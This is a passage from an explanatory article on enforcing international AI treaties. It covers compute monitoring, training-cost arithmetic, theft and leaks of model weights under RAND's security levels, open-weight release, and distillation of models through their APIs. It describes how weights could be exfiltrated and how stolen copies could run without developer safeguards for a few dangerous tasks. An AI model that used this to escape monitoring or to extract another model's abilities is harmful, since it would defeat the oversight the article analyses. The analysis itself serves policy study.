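# Can international AI treaties be enforced? Monitoring computing power, and why copying a model differs from training one

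## Training, running and copying an AI model, and what a treaty could limit

Several groups of researchers have proposed treaties under which states would limit the development of frontier models, much as arms control agreements limit warheads and missiles. Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems that perform at or near the best level yet reached. As of December 2026, no treaty limiting the training of these models is in force, so the agreements that researchers analyse are drafts and proposals.

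Whether such a treaty could work depends on how training a model differs from copying one. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, as much electricity as a small city uses, and weeks or months of continuous running. The result is a computer file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which an ordinary 10-gigabit data-centre connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. Anyone who has the copy can run the model without repeating the training. Inspectors can look for a training site the size of a factory, but they have almost nothing to look for when a model is copied.

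### How a model comes about

An AI model of this kind is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on stored numbers called weights, or parameters. A frontier model often has a trillion or more of them. Training is the computation that sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network a very large amount of text and other data in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network predicts each next token, and the training software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. By the early 2020s, leading developers were pre-training models on tens of trillions of tokens in runs of more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

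In post-training, developers refine the pre-trained network with selected examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Once the weights are final, running the model to get answers is called inference, which does not change the weights. Both post-training and inference start from existing weights, so someone who obtains a copy can go straight to either without needing the site where pre-training took place.

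### Counting the operations

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Total FLOP measures the size of a job and FLOP per second the speed of a chip, rather as kilometres measure a journey and kilometres per hour a car. A rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, shows where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error takes about four more, for a total of six. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so only those active parameters count.

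Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI computing, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for memory or for one another, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30–50% of peak. At 40%, a cluster of 100,000 H100s does 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and finishes in 3 million seconds, which is about 35 days, or 83 million chip-hours. Such a cluster would need roughly 138 megawatts by Epoch's method, which adds server and cooling overheads to each chip's rated 700 watts.

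One can thus calculate the total training compute from either the model (parameters and tokens) or the hardware (chips, hours, speed and utilisation), and an inspector with access to both sets of records could compare the results. Outsiders' estimates are much less precise. Epoch's 90% range is a factor of 3 either way for its best-documented models and a factor of about 31 for its speculative ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A treaty with a numerical limit could hardly rely on such uncertain estimates, so it would need declarations and some means of checking them.

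Running the model takes less computation per token than training it, because it requires only the forward pass. An answer of 1,000 tokens from the example model takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, or two seconds' work for a single H100 at peak speed. In practice it takes longer, and the work is spread over several chips because the weights do not fit in the memory of one. Serving a few users does not require the industrial-scale operation that training the model or serving millions does.

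### What a frontier run costs

In mid-October 2026, the average rent for an H100 was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The example run would therefore cost about $228 million at the transaction price and $294 million at the advertised one. Neither price is stable. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026, enough to add more than $50 million to the cost of the same run.

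This sum pays only for chip time on one successful run. It leaves out the staff, the data, the failed runs and, above all, the experiments a developer uses to decide what to run. To estimate how much goes on those experiments, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research and development compute spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If the example run made up a similar share of its developer's spending, the whole programme would cost between $1 billion and $2.4 billion in compute alone.

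The smaller number may matter more for a treaty. Denain and Wu point out that a company that can learn from others what works should be able to skip much of the exploration and reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Their evidence for this is thin, since it covers only three companies, and MiniMax's higher share fits the idea but Z.ai's does not. Still, the reasoning is fairly strong for a state that breaks an agreement late, after the methods have spread, because it would have to pay for the final run and perhaps little else.

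The largest training run in Epoch AI's public figures is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the worked example. Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, the largest runs of mid-2026 would use about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but this extrapolation could be well off. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. The trend has also not been smooth. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although the total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

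At a rental rate of $2.74 an hour and 40% utilisation, Grok 4's training operations would cost about $950 million. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's data to July 2026, puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the level of GPT-4 in 2023. His series is in 2023 dollars and counts each run's share of the hardware's purchase price and energy. A renter also pays the owner's profit in a tight market, which probably explains much of the gap. A fair range for the most expensive runs on public record is therefore hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion.

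Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total costs of about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

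### Why treaties would control compute

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Data and algorithms are information, so a published paper or an engineer who changes jobs can pass them on at almost no cost, and the original owner still has them. Compute is physical, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the properties that make it the most promising place to check what developers do.

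Computing power is detectable because large-scale training needs large sites. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres using satellite images and building permits. The one with the most computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, and the one with the most power, in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws more than 1,000 megawatts. Sites this large are easy to spot, but they can also finish training runs quickly. If its owner used all of Colossus 2 for one job, it could complete the 35-day example run in about three days. Monitoring that relies on a run lasting for weeks would therefore become less reliable as clusters grow.

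Computing power is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, look up their speed and measure the connections between them, while no comparable measure exists for the worth of an algorithm. Computing power is excludable too, because a chip in use in one building is unavailable to every other, and a supplier can refuse to sell it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that excludability makes compute contested, since some governments already use export controls to keep key hardware from others. A state subject to those controls may well see a treaty based on chips as a further restriction of the same kind.

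Lastly, the supply of compute is concentrated in a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the Board. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, describes further bottlenecks. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

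These four properties are useful to monitors largely because the most capable models have so far needed a lot of compute. As methods improve, reaching any given level of ability takes less compute, so monitors have to detect smaller amounts of it. A finished model has none of the four properties. A file of weights on a disk draws no power, nobody can count its copies, and anyone who has one can make another and give it away without losing their own.

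Most proposed treaties would limit computation above some threshold. The limit can apply to the total FLOP of a training run or to the FLOP per second that a group of connected chips can deliver. To check a limit on speed, inspectors only need to know which chips are where and how they connect. To check a limit on the total, they must also know what the chips did and for how long. Proposed prohibitions on total training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so the example run would violate the strictest but not the most lenient. Any such limit on single runs would also leave small experiments unrestricted, and these appear to account for most development spending.

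### Verification, enforcement and the three tasks

Verification is checking whether the parties keep an agreement, for example by sending an inspector to count the chips in a data centre. Enforcement is preventing, stopping or punishing a breach, as when a government cuts off the supply of new chips to a state that cheated. Some measures do both, such as a chip that stops working when its licence lapses. But even perfect verification doesn't guarantee enforcement, because everyone may know of a breach and do nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response open.

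Up to that point they divide the work into three tasks. Their principle is that any capacity large enough to break the agreement must be monitored.

1. Keep monitored sites within the rules, so that no data centre under inspection carries out a forbidden workload.
2. Bring every new chip under monitoring, from the factory to its installation in a monitored site.
3. Find the capacity that is hidden, meaning existing chips that nobody declared when the agreement began.

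The tasks depend on one another. If no new chips leak out of the supply chain, the search for hidden capacity has to succeed only once, for the stock that existed when the agreement began. Otherwise, it has to continue indefinitely. That stock is already large. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and the 100,000 chips in the example run are about 0.6% of that.

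Koopmanschap and Barten consider two of the tasks technically solvable because each has a crude last resort. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored site is computing, someone can switch off its power. If chips are going missing from the supply chain, the few factories that make them can stop production. Both measures would be extraordinarily expensive, and Koopmanschap and Barten set aside the legal and commercial obstacles and the question of how the United States and China would check each other's work. The search for hidden capacity has no similar last resort, because a site has to be found before it can be switched off. The search also gets harder as the threshold falls, because inspectors then have to look for smaller sites. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus mostly on sites already under monitoring.

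All three tasks concern chips, but running an existing model takes few of them. The terabyte of weights described above would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, so two ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough. Of the eight proposals, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a monitoring threshold that low, at 16 H100s.

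## Copying a finished model: theft, leaks and open release

The weights of the example model from the previous section take up a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A 10-gigabit line carries 10^10 bits a second, so it can transfer them in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Training the model took 35 days, more than 3,000 times as long, and cost over $200 million in chip time. The copy works exactly as well as the original and costs almost nothing to make.

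Copying is also very hard to detect from outside, because a terabyte is a small part of what a large data centre sends out in a day, and the file would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The developer can see more than any outsider, since its own logs can show who opened the file. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, because a file of several terabytes is easier to watch than a small one. A developer can also cap the outgoing traffic of the servers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, the example file would take more than nine days to get out, but the servers could still send about 300,000 tokens of plain text a second, at four bytes a token. The experts whom RAND interviewed argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work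 with, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to normal work. The developer controls both the cap and the logs, so a treaty inspector would see only what the developer chose to share.

Inspectors also cannot reliably confirm that a state has deleted every copy of a forbidden model. They can watch technicians wipe a disk, but that proves only that one copy is gone. To prove that no other exists, they would have to search every storage device that the state, its companies and their employees own, including devices the inspectors have never heard of. Even then they could miss an encrypted copy, because it looks like random data. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because a reactor's operating history limits how much plutonium a country can have made, which gives them a total to check against. A developer's records may show how many models it trained, but they don't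 limit how many copies could exist.

### Five levels of protection

Drawing on interviews with about 30 experts, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at a model's weights, and grouped them into nine categories. They range from software flaws and compromised suppliers to bribery and armed break-ins, and attackers have used the vast majority of them against real targets. RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined five security levels (SL), each meant to stop one class and all the weaker ones.

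| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only, logs of all sensitive interactions, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
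| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, limits on output built into the hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, protection equal to that of top-secret material, eight independent layers |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for a treaty because states become the attackers at SL4. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but within reach of state agencies. The leading agencies can mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, while SL5-type operations are limited to the few that a government gives top priority.

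At SL5, all weights except those serving customers sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody may approach them unsupervised, and guards routinely inspect devices. The developer makes its own hardware and software or buys from extremely reliable sources, and staff may not plug in an outside device even to fix a critical fault. In 2024 RAND judged this level "currently not possible". It thought the critical measures might take five years to develop and would probably need help from the national security community. Even a system that met the benchmark could only "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

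Most of this analysis assumes a foreign thief. RAND warns that developers will have a much harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. This makes the analysis less useful for arms control, where the government most likely to cheat is one with capable developers at home. Such a government does not need to steal the weights, because it can order the company to hand them over.

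### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Neither company seems to have disputed the rating. In replies quoted in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with government, and OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection.

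The rating also fits what Anthropic had already disclosed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, discusses the company's 186-page assessment of its own risks. Anthropic designed its protections against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets the standard needed to protect against those two groups. The company lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing traffic and a requirement that two people approve any access. Caveats on six of the ten are blacked out in the public version, with no indication of which six.

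Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to it alone because less careful competitors would then set the pace of AI development. Anthropic adds that developers who are all subject to a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. This would lower the security costs of joining a treaty, but members would have to trust one another to keep the rules even if they held a stolen copy, and whether a member has one is the hardest thing to check.

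A treaty that limits training could make stealing model weights more tempting. An existing model would be worth more to a state that may not train a more capable one and would risk detection by doing so in secret. Similarly, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as developers close other ways of extracting a model's abilities, according to the *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* commentary.

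### Thefts and leaks on record

As of early December 2026, no foreign state or criminal group is publicly confirmed to have stolen a leading developer's weights. But RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, that permanently put one of the most capable models of its time outside its developer's control: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both companies had given copies to selected outsiders, and someone passed them on.

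The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public, and such intrusions usually last for years before anyone finds them. Claims that spies have infiltrated the companies are no better supported. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article gives no evidence beyond his opinion and his complaint that vetting is minimal. The companies do appear to take the danger seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA.

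The confirmed break-ins did not give the intruders any model's weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Because they could not copy the models, Anthropic was able to end their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which would have been impossible if they had had the weights on their own computers.

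The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. Protecting this kind of know-how requires different defences from protecting model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five more security levels, which a developer would add on top of suitable protection for its weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation. The experts consulted rated spying through human sources and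 lapses by staff as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means few people know the whole of a method. At the top two levels, this would involve shielded facilities, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would disrupt daily work more than guarding a server room does, and some might be impossible without government help.

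Stolen insights matter to a treaty because they reduce the computing power needed for forbidden training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years of unpublished progress could reach the same result with an eighth of the computation. The thief would still need chips, so stolen insights are a less immediate danger than stolen weights.

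### Open release

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which for a treaty amounts to copying with permission. Chinese companies now publish the best of these open-weight models. Moonshot, for example, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Nobody needs to steal such a model, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies if it later changes its policy.

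Publishing a model helps some users more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference using the time each kind of user would take to get an equivalent model another way, such as through theft, a competitor's release or their own development. If a group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). This is also the share of the model's usefulness that publication adds for the group at that date. In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and 0.70 for defenders such as software maintainers. After one year, publication adds 39% of the model's usefulness for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. For opportunists with no other route, λ is close to zero and publication adds nearly 100%.

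These rates are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on them. Commey compares four release policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted publication, and each is the best option under some plausible values. The ordering of the groups is more believable than the numbers. A ban on publication would delay a lone criminal for much longer than a hostile state, so a treaty that included one would do more against misuse by individuals than against cheating by governments.

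A milder rule would require a delay before publication, during which selected defenders could use the model to repair weaknesses. Commey points out that the delay gives them a head start only if they finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before the release date. If defenders complete the work at rate μ and the delay lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

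The formula gives about 52% for a six-month delay, if repairs take half a year on average (μ = 2) and adversaries have Commey's rate of 0.95. A longer delay would raise the figure, but not above 68% even if the model were never released, because some adversaries would find a substitute before the repairs were finished.

For models already published, a treaty could require large download sites to remove them and forbid cloud companies to offer them as a service. Neither measure would affect someone who already has the file, but both would deter some casual users. Commey's model gives weight to this kind of deterrence, because a safeguard that an expert can remove still stops some of the people who never try to remove it. Parties could also agree not to publish future models above a certain capability. That agreement would have to include nearly every state with capable developers, because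 a single publisher outside it could supply the whole world.

### What the copier still lacks

Whoever copies a model gets its present abilities. They can post-train it, and they can run it without the safeguards the developer applies to its commercial service, as ProtoThema notes. They do not get the training data, the code, the experience of failed experiments, or the cluster needed to train a successor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. But a state that relies on copying will fall behind again with each new model unless it keeps stealing or builds its own industry.

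Running the copy also takes chips. RAND names only two requirements for abusing stolen weights: computing power for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves. The computing power needed depends on the scale of use. The example model needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so an H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed would produce 50 tokens a second. Two eight-chip servers would then produce about 69 million tokens a day and cost about $1,050 a day to rent, at the earlier rate of $2.74 per chip-hour. A public service that gave 100 million people 10,000 tokens each per day would need about 230,000 H100s, more than twice the cluster that trained the model.

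Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this second kind of cost could make copying much less important. Models have been found to give better answers when they reason for longer before replying. If training compute stays at about the level of GPT-4 while the inference behind each answer grows a hundredfold, a thief still has to pay for all the inference. The theft saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord takes to be falling about fourfold a year as methods and chips improve. At the scale of today's leading services, running the model would cost far more than training it. A given stock of chips could also run only a hundredth as many copies at once. For the same reasons, Ord expects open-weight models to become less useful and less dangerous.

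With the figures above, a hundredfold rise in tokens per user would increase the public service's needs from 230,000 H100s to 23 million, more than the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in the world. At Ord's rate of decline, the $228 million a thief saves by copying the example model today would fall to $57 million in a year and about $14 million in two.

Part of the premise has not held, however. Training compute has kept growing beyond the level of GPT-4, so each new model's weights have embodied more computation than the last. Ord also considers a second scenario, which he finds harder to judge, in which developers use inference during training. They let a model reason at length and then train its successor to reach the same answers directly. Anyone who copies the successor's weights benefits from that computation without having to repeat it. A treaty could weaken the argument further. Stolen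 models become cheaper to replace as research and chips improve, so an agreement that slowed this progress would let old weights keep their value for longer.

Ord's point about running costs still holds, but it concerns large-scale use. Much of the feared harm from a stolen model, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, may require only a few tasks done well. If one such task took 10 million tokens of reasoning, a thousand times what each user of the public service gets in a day, the two servers could complete about seven a day, at roughly $150 each. Ord himself stresses that users can use a lot of inference on one hard problem and little on the rest, and warns that someone could do this to raise a model to a higher tier of ability for a few important jobs. The cost of inference would therefore do little to stop a thief who wants a single dangerous answer, though it would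 hinder one who wants to run a national economy on the model.

### Possession and mass use

A treaty can partly control mass use of a model, because running one for millions of people takes hundreds of thousands of chips and a great deal of power. If the service is public, its customers will also know about it. Mass use is still harder to control than training. Ord notes that inference is much easier to spread over many locations, so monitors would have to rely more on counting chips than on finding giant buildings. A state could also run a forbidden model on chips it has declared for permitted work, and inspectors would notice only if they could tell which model the chips were running.

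A treaty can do little to control who possesses a finished model. Parties can agree on how to guard the copies they admit to having, and they can ban publication, since a breach would be obvious at once. But they cannot establish that a state or a company has no copy, and they have little chance of finding one that runs on two servers in an ordinary office building. If the parties want nobody to have a model, controls have to take effect before its training run ends.

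## Distillation: training a new model on another model's answers

A cap on outgoing traffic can hold back a file of weights, but it has to let through the text a developer sells. Someone who collects enough of that text can train another model on it, which is called distillation. This transfers some of the original model's abilities without access to its weights. Distillation still requires a training run, but a much smaller one than the original's, so it falls between copying a model and training one from scratch.

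### How it works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the new one the student. The student's developer assembles questions and tasks (prompts) and sends them to the teacher, usually through an API, the interface that lets customers' software use the model. The developer stores the answers and discards the bad ones, for example by running the code the teacher wrote to check that it works. The student then trains on the remaining answers in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. It learns to predict each answer one token at a time, as in pre-training, except that the text now comes from the teacher.

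Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "distillation" once had a narrower meaning. In the original 2015 method, the student model learned the probability that the teacher model gave to every possible next token. Commercial services do not reveal the information this requires, so outsiders can train only on the text of the teacher's answers.

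The most useful part of the teacher's output is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Without it, the data would be very hard to train on, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning by default, and Lambert thinks Google began to hide Gemini's because it feared distillation.

Distillation can work with fairly little data. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian account of a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a figure of about 4 billion tokens for a fuller transfer from R1, a reasoning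 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

By the rule of thumb for training compute, training a student with 32 billion parameters on those 4 billion tokens would take 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^9, or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could do this in 530 hours, for about $1,500. The strictest training limit proposed for a treaty, 10^24 FLOP, is 1,300 times as high. Pre-training the same student on 20 trillion tokens would take 5,000 times as much computation as the distillation and would exceed that limit. A distiller can avoid pre-training only by starting from a model that someone else has already pre-trained, such as an open-weight one.

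### What the student learns

DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Epoch AI compares their scores on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
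| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but does little better than guessing on GPQA, which offers four answers per question. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's broad abilities. Distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in general use, and OpenAI's "mini" models are often weak at recalling facts.

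A 2023 experiment by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues shows how much distillation depends on the student's own pre-training. They trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Increasing the data from 25 million to 150 million tokens brought essentially no improvement in a model with 13 billion parameters. The students picked up ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge, and starting from a better base model helped more than adding answers.

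Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point and attributes the major gains to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Lambert notes that the student must produce its own attempts in that stage rather than use another model's, and that producing them takes most of the computing power. A company that wants to come near the frontier by distillation therefore still needs a capable base model and a large supply of chips.

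### The American advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, these companies have used millions of requests since at least late 2024 to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

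Anthropic had published more specific numbers in February 2026, counting over 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Lambert guesses that an exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, for a total of 150 to 400 billion, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible for a model of the size DeepSeek was then building. But at 25,000 tokens each, its 150,000 exchanges come to 3.75 billion tokens, close to the amount that was enough to distill R1 into smaller models.

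The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's claim to have trained its V3 model for $5.6 million, which they call misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The figure is believable as the price of chip time for one final run. Epoch AI estimates that R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $7.6 million at 40% utilisation and $2.74 an hour. But the $5.6 million excludes all other costs, and purchased answers may not be the largest of these. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs made up 10–23% of research and development compute. If the share was the same at DeepSeek, its research and development compute would have cost $24–56 million in total, before any spending on other companies' models.

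Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 a month later. At least eight of the 12 were released after that, including Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July) and GPT-5 (August). DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but that would not explain the inclusion of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, after the stated period. The agencies also say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, to improve its M2 model, which had come out in October. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away.

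The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is possible but doubtful. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that Fable 5 launched only 37 days before Kimi K3's release on 16 July 2026. Moonshot could have added some of Fable's answers late in post-training, but Lambert thinks the timing means they probably had no effect. Anthropic's counts still support the wider accusation, but the doubts about Kimi K3 suggest that the agencies assembled the lists carelessly. A treaty body would need better evidence before it found a state in breach.

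China rejected the advisory the next day. *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (National Law Review, 2026) translates the ministry's reply in full. The ministry calls the accusation baseless, but most of the reply defends distillation as a common, neutral technique. It also accuses Washington of double standards because American companies distill Chinese models too, and threatens countermeasures if the United States uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry has a point about double standards, since *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that an American laboratory trained a model on the outputs of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. However, Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

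### How much of the catching-up it explains

Epoch AI has made the best attempt to separate the effects of distillation from those of a company's own work. It starts by noting that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with a tenth of the compute could try to make up for it by inventing better methods, imitating its rivals' methods or training on their models' answers. Epoch AI doubts that the first two narrow the gap much, because richer companies also invent and imitate. Distillation, however, mostly helps companies that are behind.

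The compute savings from distillation look large on single tests. Student models trained on R1's answers matched the GPQA scores of ordinary models that had used several times as much pre-training compute, and the MATH scores of models that had used hundreds of times as much or more. There is less evidence across a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

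Lambert puts the effect lower, writing in his July 2026 review of Kimi K3 for Interconnects that distillation from closed American models contributed at most a relatively small amount. Moonshot attributes K3's roughly 2.5-fold efficiency gain over Kimi K2 to changes in architecture, training methods and data. Lambert also expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. He finds it most useful when a company enters a field where it has little of its own data, and notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

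These two views are compatible, since Epoch AI estimates what distillation could save and Lambert judges what it did for particular models. Neither fits easily with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. A direct test would be to retrain a model such as Kimi K3 without the distilled data, which nobody outside Moonshot could do. On the public evidence, distillation probably gives its users the equivalent of a few times more compute, but most of their progress probably comes from their own research and chips. Cutting them off might therefore only delay them. The blog Interconnected predicts a temporary setback, mainly for independent companies that lack their own data. The Zyphra developer thinks Chinese experts could write much of the missing data, though it would cost more.

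### The lag behind the frontier

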